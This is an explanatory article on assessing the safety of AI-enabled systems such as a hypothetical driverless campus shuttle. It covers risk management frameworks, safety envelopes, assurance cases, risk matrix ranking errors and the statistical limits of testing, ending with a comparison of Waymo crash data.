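# Managing what cannot be known about AI systems: risk frameworks, safety envelopes and assurance cases

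## What is known and unknown about an AI system before use

An AI-enabled system is a machine or service in which a learned component affects what happens, together with its users and surroundings. A learned component is software that developers train on examples instead of writing out rules, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough without knowing everything it will meet or how it will respond. Engineers' three main tools for making this decision are risk management frameworks, safety envelopes and assurance cases. How much each tool helps depends on what the decision-maker does not know.

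### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as worn brakes or fog. Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft standards, breaks the likelihood down into how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. Ice on a road that nobody uses is a hazard with next to no risk. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

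Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developers have applied all their safety measures, and it is almost never zero. The ISO/IEC guide considers a product safe when this risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in that context. In the guide, "safe" means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though people often take it to mean protection from all hazards. The limit to recognized hazards causes much of the difficulty with AI, because risk estimates leave out any hazard that nobody has recognized. The estimated residual risk can therefore be well below the real risk, and nobody can tell this from the estimate alone.

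### A shuttle on a campus

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers between university buildings. It travels at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² on dry ground. A learned detector identifies pedestrians 20 m away.

The shuttle covers 8 × 0.5 = 4 m before the brakes act and another 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 m while braking, so it stops in 12 m, with 8 m to spare. A test team can measure speed, reaction time and braking in an empty car park. But the 20 m is a claim about how a trained network responds to pedestrians, including those it has never encountered, and its meaning depends on what counts as a pedestrian.

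### Why there is no complete specification

Engineers normally start from a specification, which states what the software must do for every input it may receive. They refine it level by level, from the whole vehicle down to single components, and check each level against the one above. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctioning electronics and software, assumes a complete specification. They ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Evidence suggests that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed to convey the rest. This is a large part of why developers train a network, so writing the specification more carefully would not solve the problem.

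Attempts to specify pedestrian detection in writing have left gaps. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes a student in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would include the student, but also drivers sitting in parked vans. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a more practical example, which requires each box that a detector draws around a pedestrian in an image to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A tester can check this, but a detector that never draws a box also passes. Developers therefore need further requirements for missed pedestrians, and the guidance notes that a complete set is very hard to write.

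Salay and Czarnecki think the training examples cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers an unlimited range of inputs, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may be unrepresentative and often contains few of the rare, dangerous cases. Training does not amount to verification either, because it makes the network fit its examples, and that fit is weak evidence of how the network will behave on other inputs.

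Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remains usable when a component has no specification or cannot be interpreted. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remained usable. With a specification but a component that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems.

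Specifying requirements in precise numbers does not solve the problem either. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first "eyes-off" driving system, considers a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m and measure the distance to within 1 m. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and thorough testing will always find violations. The paper argues that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer industry guidance on AI in vehicles, does not resolve this because it presupposes that someone has already translated the risk target for the whole vehicle into performance figures for the learned component.

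### The semantic gap

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on regulating automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. The intentions are implicit, ambiguous and varied, while the specification is explicit and concrete and therefore covers less. They give three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings, the same qualities in the system itself, including its interactions with other machines and people, and the transfer of decisions from a human to the system. A campus can tell a human driver to "take it easy on graduation day" and rely on the driver to work out what that means around families posing for photographs in the road, but somebody has to specify it for an automated shuttle.

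Developers who train a system on examples do not have to write its behaviour down, but *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that they must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In the paper's example, a classifier gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. The change is obviously wrong, but it would be hard to state in advance the requirement that it breaks.

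Machine learning causes only part of this uncertainty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty of an open world from the uncertainty that learned components add. Developers of hand-written software would have the same trouble foreseeing the graduation crowd. AI adds opacity and a tendency for outputs to change sharply after small changes in the input. Replacing the shuttle's detector with simpler technology would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty, and some residual risk would remain with any choice of technology.

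### Two ways of sorting uncertainty

Burton and McDermid sort uncertainty by where it arises.

- **Specification uncertainty** concerns what safe behaviour is. Should the shuttle stop for someone who stands at the kerb looking at a phone?
- **Technical uncertainty** concerns how the components will perform, for example how the detector copes with low sun.
- **Assurance uncertainty** concerns the argument that the system is safe. Test results from June may or may not support a claim about November.

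The first two kinds of uncertainty increase the third, because nobody can argue convincingly that a system meets a vague requirement or that a badly measured component performs well. All three also depend on the task. Burton and McDermid expect less of each kind from a function that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about speed than from pedestrian recognition in a city.

The other division classifies uncertainty by what more evidence can do about it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more evidence can help measure it but can't remove it. Werling and colleagues give the example of whether a pedestrian steps into the lane. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence reduces it. Their example is the exact diameter of a car's wheels, which the car needs to measure its speed and can estimate more accurately as it drives. Ontological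 uncertainty is ignorance of factors that the developers' models leave out, the "unknown unknowns".

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) explain these kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who repeatedly records the planets' positions can estimate the probability of finding a planet in a given region, but aleatoric uncertainty remains about where the planet is at any one moment. The estimates are slightly off because the records are finite, and this epistemic error shrinks with more observations. Then the planets start to move in a way the model rules out, because there is a third planet. Refining the old estimates will not help, and the observer needs a different model.

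The example also shows that "aleatoric" describes a model as much as the world. If we model the same two planets using Newton's laws and their starting positions, their motion involves no chance. Likewise, a student stepping off the kerb is less random to someone who has the lecture timetable than to someone who only counts crossings per hour.

Werling and colleagues consider the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty useful but not crucial, since both end up in the same probability calculation. In their hypothetical example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Because 1,000 encounters cannot prove a failure rate of zero, the estimated rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 out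 of 100,000 encounters.

The assumption after that "if" is subject to ontological uncertainty. If an unforeseen condition makes two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case nine times out of ten. Nothing in the calculation would look wrong. So Gansch and Adee seem right to insist on the extra category, even though they admit that its border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred. ISO 21448, a standard for cars that covers hazards arising without any component breaking, uses the related term "unknown triggering conditions" for situations that expose a weakness nobody has yet found. Burton and McDermid consider some of these conditions inevitable in complex systems.

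### Knowing and controlling

People do not always need to understand a system to control it, and understanding it is not always enough.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant that might steer violently out of its lane. Engineers can cap the steering force at a level the driver can manage. The cap works regardless of what the software computes and does not need to perceive the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, build a strategy on this idea. They consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components thoroughly, so they guard these components with simpler, better understood ones and base their confidence on the guards.

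The shuttle can also illustrate the opposite case. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 6 m ahead. The developers understand the situation perfectly. The shuttle needs 12 m to stop, including the 4 m it travels before the brakes act, so it reaches the pedestrian at almost 7 m/s. Only a lower speed, chosen beforehand, would have helped, because more knowledge at that moment would not change the outcome.

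Control still requires some knowledge. Gansch and Adee cite the cybernetician Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. For example, the designers of the steering cap had to know how a car responds to steering, though not how the network works. Preventing collisions with pedestrians requires more, because a guard needs data on where the pedestrians are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards are difficult to build without learned perception. If the shuttle's guard relied on the same detector as the shuttle, it would miss the same people.

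### The three tools

A risk management framework is an organisation's repeated process for finding, rating, treating and reviewing risks. It deals with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about hazards that somebody has thought of, but does little to address ontological uncertainty, because nobody can rate a hazard that hasn't been identified.

A safety envelope is the set of limits within which developers argue that a system is safe. It consists of stated operating conditions (the operational design domain) and limits that the system enforces while it runs. It reduces specification and technical uncertainty by excluding some situations. It also gives some protection even against ontological uncertainty, since a shuttle that never leaves the campus cannot encounter unforeseen situations on a motorway.

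An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. It addresses assurance uncertainty by showing which evidence supports each claim and where specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters, remain.

Surprises inside the envelope are the hardest to deal with. Gansch and Adee doubt that building in tolerance will help much, because designers can account only for what they know. They have more confidence in monitoring the system in use. For the shuttle, that means discovering some hazards while it is carrying passengers.

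## Risk management frameworks: listing, rating and treating hazards

### The ISO 31000 cycle

Most risk management frameworks, including the ones AI companies write for their most capable models, follow some version of the cycle in ISO 31000. This is a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which is broader than the likelihood and severity of harm and also covers lost money and even pleasant surprises. The steps work the same way under either definition. The operator of the campus shuttle would go through them like this:

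1. Context: the operator decides what the exercise covers (one shuttle, six stops, term time), who could get hurt and how much risk would be acceptable.
2. Identification: a team lists the hazards and how each could lead to harm.
3. Analysis: the team estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and notes how sure it is of the estimate.
4. Evaluation: the operator compares each estimate with the criteria from step 1 and decides which risks need action.
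5. Treatment: the operator avoids the risk, makes it less likely, makes the harm less severe, shares the cost (for instance through insurance) or knowingly keeps it.
6. Review: the team checks whether the treatments work and whether anything has changed, and starts again where necessary.

Throughout the process, the operator also keeps records and consults the people affected. Each step uses the results of the previous one, so a hazard that the team misses in step 2 won't be analysed, evaluated or treated unless the review finds it.

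### The NIST framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies similar ideas to AI. It is voluntary, applies to every sector and divides the work into four functions. In Map, an organisation establishes the context and identifies risks. In Measure, it analyses the risks and runs tests. In Manage, it prioritises and treats the risks, and responds when something goes wrong. Govern covers policies, training and responsibilities, such as who has the authority to take the shuttle out of service. The organisation carries out the first three for each system, while Govern applies to all its work on AI risk.

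Under the framework's Measure function, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Under Manage, it follows a procedure for responding to a previously unknown risk once it is identified. These are sensible demands, though documenting an unmeasurable risk does not reduce it. The framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so two universities could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same shuttle.

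NIST is now revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These removals would not change how an engineer rates a pedestrian hazard.

Another NIST project is more relevant to machines like the shuttle. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced on 7 April that NIST would write a "profile", a version of the framework for a particular area, on AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists transportation among the sectors. The note's examples include vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", and plant monitoring that checks for conditions outside "verified regions of validity". Both examples belong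 to the safety envelope approach, so NIST seems to want operators to combine safety envelopes with the risk framework. But the note contains only intentions and requests for input, and by early December 2026 NIST had apparently published neither a draft profile nor the revised framework.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 9 of the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess AI risks in a repeatable way, treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It has to compare its safeguards with a list in the standard and justify leaving out any on that list. It also has to audit itself and have its top management review the results.

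An outside auditor can certify all this. The certificate would be good evidence that the shuttle's developer has a working process for handling risk, but weak evidence that the shuttle is safe, because the auditor examines the organisation and not the vehicle, and the standard sets no maximum level of risk.

In the European Union, risk management becomes a legal duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page with the current text of the AI Act's article on the subject, describes a continuous process over the system's whole life. The provider must:

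- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that show up in data from monitoring the system after its release;
- take measures against the risks, first by removing or reducing them through design, then by controlling the ones that remain, and by informing and, where appropriate, training users;
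- test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

Article 9 requires the provider to judge that the residual risk is acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. The second judgement matters because fifty hazards that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total risk.

The words "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" limit the first duty to hazards that somebody could have listed beforehand. Unforeseen hazards show up in the monitoring data, when the system is already in use.

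None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards providers could follow to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development.

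Article 9 will probably never apply directly to the shuttle, even though its detector looks clearly like high-risk AI. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance in a car as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could cause a collision. But the EU's approval laws for motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, and the Act applies to products in that section mainly through sector-specific rules. A shuttle that never leaves private roads might count as machinery instead, but the 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B too.

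### Searching for triggering conditions

All these documents require organisations to identify risks but give little guidance on how. One method comes from ISO 21448, the car standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. It divides driving situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups.

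For the known hazardous situations, engineers start from a weakness, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun, and work out which conditions trigger it. Then they improve the design or restrict where and when the vehicle may drive. For the unknown ones, they drive and simulate in varied conditions and look for surprises. Finding a hazardous situation this way makes it known, but it stays just as dangerous until somebody treats it.

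At the end, the developers have to argue that the remaining unknown situations are rare enough. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. They also expect the search to work much better for obvious conditions, such as lighting, than for complicated combinations of surroundings and system states, which may be impossible to predict.

They also object that the standard concentrates on technical performance. They want analysts to consider "systemic failures" as well, which come from interactions between components, people and surroundings. For example, a driver and an automated system can each respond reasonably to the information it has about the road and still work against each other. Older methods help little here because they mainly deal with parts that break. Failure modes and effects analysis examines how each part could fail and what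 would follow, while fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally they look for scenarios in which those unsafe commands could occur.

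For the shuttle, the loss is death or injury, and one hazard is that the shuttle moves while somebody is in its path and too close for it to stop. A driving computer commands the motor and brakes. It gets information from the pedestrian detector, and a remote operator can order it to stop or go. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for braking:

| Type of unsafe command | Example for the shuttle |
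|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | The computer doesn't brake for a pedestrian ahead |
| Given when it causes harm | The computer brakes hard on an empty road and a standing passenger falls |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins when the pedestrian is 10 m away, but the shuttle needs 12 m to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes at a stop while somebody is still in front |

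The computer could release the brakes too soon if a student drops a phone in front of the waiting shuttle and crouches to pick it up. Few of the detector's training images show crouching people, and from this close the camera captures only a back and a rucksack. The detector reports no pedestrian, and the shuttle pulls away. Every component has worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would not have found this case. ISO 21448 calls the crouching a triggering condition.

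Including people in the control structure also shows that the remote operator is not a separate safeguard if the "path clear" message on the operator's screen comes from the same detector.

STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the analysts' diagram of the system. If the analysts leave out the delivery robots that share the campus roads, no scenario will include the robots. The method makes the search for hazards more systematic, but it does not show when the search is complete.

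### One row of the risk register

A risk register is a table where an organisation records its hazards, their ratings and what it has decided to do about them. To fill in a row for the crouching student, the operator must estimate exposure, the chance of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm. All the figures here are invented.

The shuttle leaves a stop 50,000 times a year. Video from the stops suggests that somebody is crouching in front of it at one departure in 10,000, or five times a year. In 100 trials with a crouching dummy, the detector missed it 10 times. The operator guesses that one person in five would fail to get out of the way. That makes 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years.

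As a treatment, the operator fits a simple ultrasonic sensor to the bumper, which keeps the brakes on while anything is within 1 m. In 100 trials, the sensor missed the dummy twice. If the two sensors' misses are independent, the expected rate falls to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years.

Many organisations then turn frequency and severity into a single rating with a risk matrix. This one suits the shuttle:

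| | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (more than once a year) | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional (once in 1 to 100 years) | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than once in 100 years) | Low | Low | Medium |

The full row, turned on its side to fit the page, looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 17 |
| Hazard | Shuttle pulls away from a stop with a person directly in front |
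| Scenario | Person crouches, detector misses the person, computer releases the brakes |
| Worst credible harm | Death |
| Existing measures | Pedestrian detector; remote operator, who relies on the same detector |
| Risk before treatment | 0.1 a year, occasional; death: **high** |
| Treatment | Bumper sensor keeps the brakes on while anything is within 1 m |
| Residual risk | 0.002 a year, rare; death: **medium** |
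| Evidence | 100 dummy trials per sensor; two weeks of video |
| Weakest points | "One in five" is a guess; nobody has tested whether the sensors miss the same people |
| Owner | Head of campus transport |
| Decision | Accept for one term |
| Review | After any contact or near miss, after any software update, and at the end of term |

The field for weak points is easy to leave out, but it is probably the most useful one in the row. In a large organisation, people at the top may never see it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how registers from lower levels feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The university's board may see only the "medium" rating from row 17.

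### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

That word can mislead even when every estimate behind it is correct. Suppose sudden stops bruise a passenger 0.9 times a year, and the shuttle's mirror seriously injures a cyclist 0.02 times a year. The operator counts a serious injury as ten times as bad as a bruise. The bruises then come to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units of harm a year and the cyclist injuries to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The matrix rates the bruises low and the cyclist injuries medium, although the bruises cause more than four times as much expected harm.

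Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a better choice of cells would not solve this. If probability and severity are each measured from 0 to 1 and multiplied to get the risk, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve. For example, 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.4 both equal 0.16. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so their edges cannot follow the curve.

Two neighbouring cells in a risk matrix might both cover probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4, with the left cell covering severities from 0.2 to 0.4 and the right cell severities from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard near the top right corner of the left cell can have a risk of 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15, while one near the bottom left corner of the right cell can have a risk of 0.21 × 0.41 = 0.09. If the left cell is "low" and the right cell is "high", the matrix ranks these two hazards the wrong way round. Even the modest requirement that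 every high risk exceed every low one therefore prevents low and high cells from sharing an edge. A band of medium cells has to separate them, and hazards in that band are hard to compare with any others.

Even the smallest possible matrix can reliably rank only a small share of hazard pairs. It splits both scales at 0.5 and rates a hazard high if both values are above the split, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Every high risk is then at least 0.25 and every low risk at most 0.25, so the matrix always ranks a high and a low hazard correctly. If we pick two hazards at random, with all values equally likely and independent, the chance of getting one high and one low is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. In the other seven cases out of eight, the hazards either get the same rating or get different ratings that may put them in the wrong order.

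Things get worse if severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Probability | Severity | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every low hazard on this line has a risk above 0.125, and every medium hazard has a risk below it. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium hazards wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly on average. Cox calls the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proof, calls the possibility of ranking errors "seriously counter-intuitive".

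The shuttle's hazards partly follow this pattern, since jolts are common and mild while collisions with pedestrians are rare and can kill. But the hazards don't lie exactly on a line, so the operator's matrix won't necessarily do worse than random guessing. It will still produce some errors, and nobody can spot them from the ratings alone.

### What defenders of matrices reply

Talbot (2018) defends matrices while accepting most of this criticism. Talbot repeats Cox's list of limitations and adds that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but argues that matrices are practical because they give a workshop timely results and show complex data at a glance. In another article, Talbot argues that the critics examine matrices in isolation from the inputs people use in practice, and compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people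 use the drug.

I̶n̶p̶u̶t̶s̶ do matter for some of the complaints.

Two people who understand "occasional" differently will rate the same hazard differently. A team can fix that by defining the word as once in 1 to 100 years, but better inputs don't fix the ranking errors. The matrix put the bruises and the cyclist in the wrong order even though the figures for both were exact.

The operator can avoid the problem by keeping the numbers in the register, ranking hazards by them and using the matrix only for display. But if the numbers are guesses and the true frequency could be ten times higher or lower, ranking by them is also unreliable, and a coarse rating loses little information.

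### Hazards that are not on the list

Every rating method starts from the list of hazards, so leaving a hazard off the list has the same effect as scoring its risk as zero. Suppose the residual risks in the shuttle's register add up to 0.01 deaths a year. On the first snowy day, students lie flat on sledges and slide across the road, too low for the detector and the bumper sensor. If this adds 0.05 deaths a year, the true total is 0.06, but the register still shows 0.01 because nobody listed the sledges.

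This also penalises careful work. A team that thinks of the sledges reports six times the risk of a team that doesn't, for the same shuttle on the same campus. A university that compared two bids by their register totals might choose the developer who had looked less carefully for hazards.

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have not seen, and software inspectors use the same method for bugs. Two teams could use it for hazards by searching separately. If one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so both teams missed about five.

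The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the strange ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is better than assuming the list is complete, but it does not identify the missing hazards or show how severe they might be.

### Whether frameworks reduce harm

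Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. The equivalent test for a whole framework is whether organisations cause less harm after adopting it. In the summary of its framework, NIST sets out what the framework is meant to achieve and expects lessons to come from its use, but reports no measured reduction in harm.

A convincing test would be hard to run. Organisations that volunteer for a framework were probably more careful to begin with, so a lower accident rate among them would be weak evidence that the framework works. Serious accidents are also rare. The operator expected the crouching accident only once in ten years even before treatment, so a single campus could run its shuttle for decades without learning whether row 17 made a difference.

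## Safety targets and how much testing can prove

How long a campus would have to wait for evidence about its shuttle depends on how safe the shuttle has to be. Engineering alone cannot determine the required level of safety, because a risk is tolerable only if society accepts it.

A target of zero risk would not work, because a shuttle could meet it only by staying parked. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that overly cautious driving would sacrifice the mobility that people want from the vehicle.

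### Ways to set the target

British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The bumper sensor in row 17 prevents about one accident every ten years, so the operator should clearly fit it. Suppose another sensor would prevent the remaining 0.002 accidents a year and cost £2 million over ten years. That is £100 million per accident prevented, and the operator could reasonably decide not to fit it.

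ALARP permits different levels of risk in different places, because a measure that is cheap for one operator may be expensive for another. Regulators usually add an upper limit on risk that operators must meet whatever the cost. Without such a limit, testers have no figure to test against.

Other rules compare the machine with a human. According to Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, both UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither gives a figure for that level. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes one attempt to measure competence, in which expert assessors record their opinions of a human's driving.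 So far it is a proof of concept for keeping a distance from the car ahead on a motorway.

A competent driver is a tougher standard than an average one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, cites figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a few percent of all miles, the death rate for sober drivers is about 40% below the average. A self-driving vehicle could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober one.

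A fixed harm rate, such as at most one serious injury per 10 million km, is the easiest target to test. The university still has to justify the figure, probably from the record of human drivers, and a limit per kilometre permits more injuries as the fleet grows.

"Positive risk balance" requires an automated vehicle to pose less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. A similar principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), compares a new system with existing ones. Because both are based on total harm, they can permit harm to shift from one group to another. Suppose the campus minibus injures eight passengers and two cyclists per 10 million km, while the shuttle would injure three passengers and four cyclists. The total would fall from ten to seven, but the risk would double for cyclists, who don't use the shuttle. The EU's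 comparison with a competent driver has the same weakness, because it also uses the overall level of risk.

The university could require that no group be worse off. It would then have to test the risk to each group separately, with less data for each.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the shuttles have covered n kilometres without a serious injury. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely the record. To find the rate at which a clean record has only a 5% chance, we set e^(−λn) = 0.05 and solve:

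λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the zero-failure bound, also known as the rule of three. With no injuries in n kilometres, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of fleets would drive n kilometres without an injury. It does not mean that the shuttle has a 95% probability of meeting its target, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the shuttle before the test.

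For a target of one serious injury per 10 million km, the required test distance n is about 30 million km. Twenty shuttles that each drive 25,000 km a year cover a total of 500,000 km a year, so the test would take 60 years. If one serious injury happened during the test, the required distance would rise to about 47 million km, or 95 years of driving.

The test can also reject vehicles that are safer than required. A shuttle with half the permitted injury rate would cause 1.5 injuries on average in 30 million km, so its chance of causing none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. It would therefore fail the zero-injury test 78% of the time.

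Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate.

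### Earlier results on critical software

Researchers had already found this problem in aviation, where targets are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. A system this reliable would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

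Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement does not make testing short enough to be practical, because bugs get harder to find as they become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

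They found an exception for systems that handle few inputs. If a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same target takes 1.3 years. This doesn't help with the shuttle's detector, which processes images continuously. It might help with an emergency function that has to act once a month, if testers can reproduce the emergencies realistically and check each response quickly.

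Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record lets us predict. If we treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance that a system with n clean hours will run for another m hours without failing is n ÷ (n + m). When m equals n, that chance is one half. After 30 million kilometres without an injury, the university could therefore put the chance of another 30 million without one at only 50%. To predict much more than this, it would need strong evidence from outside the test.

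### What Waymo's record supports

Robotaxis now provide far more data than any of these researchers had. Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page, which presents the company's own figures, covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It reports about 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the just over 1,000 expected at the human rate. It also reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected.

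The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to deal with a difference in reporting: in the years they studied, companies had to report even tiny scrapes of their automated cars to the federal regulator, while human drivers left many crashes unreported. The three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo, but the result for injuries is very close to the company's own:

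| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Company | Independent, with Waymo's mileage |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate comparison |
| Deaths alone | No separate comparison | None, with about one fatal crash expected |

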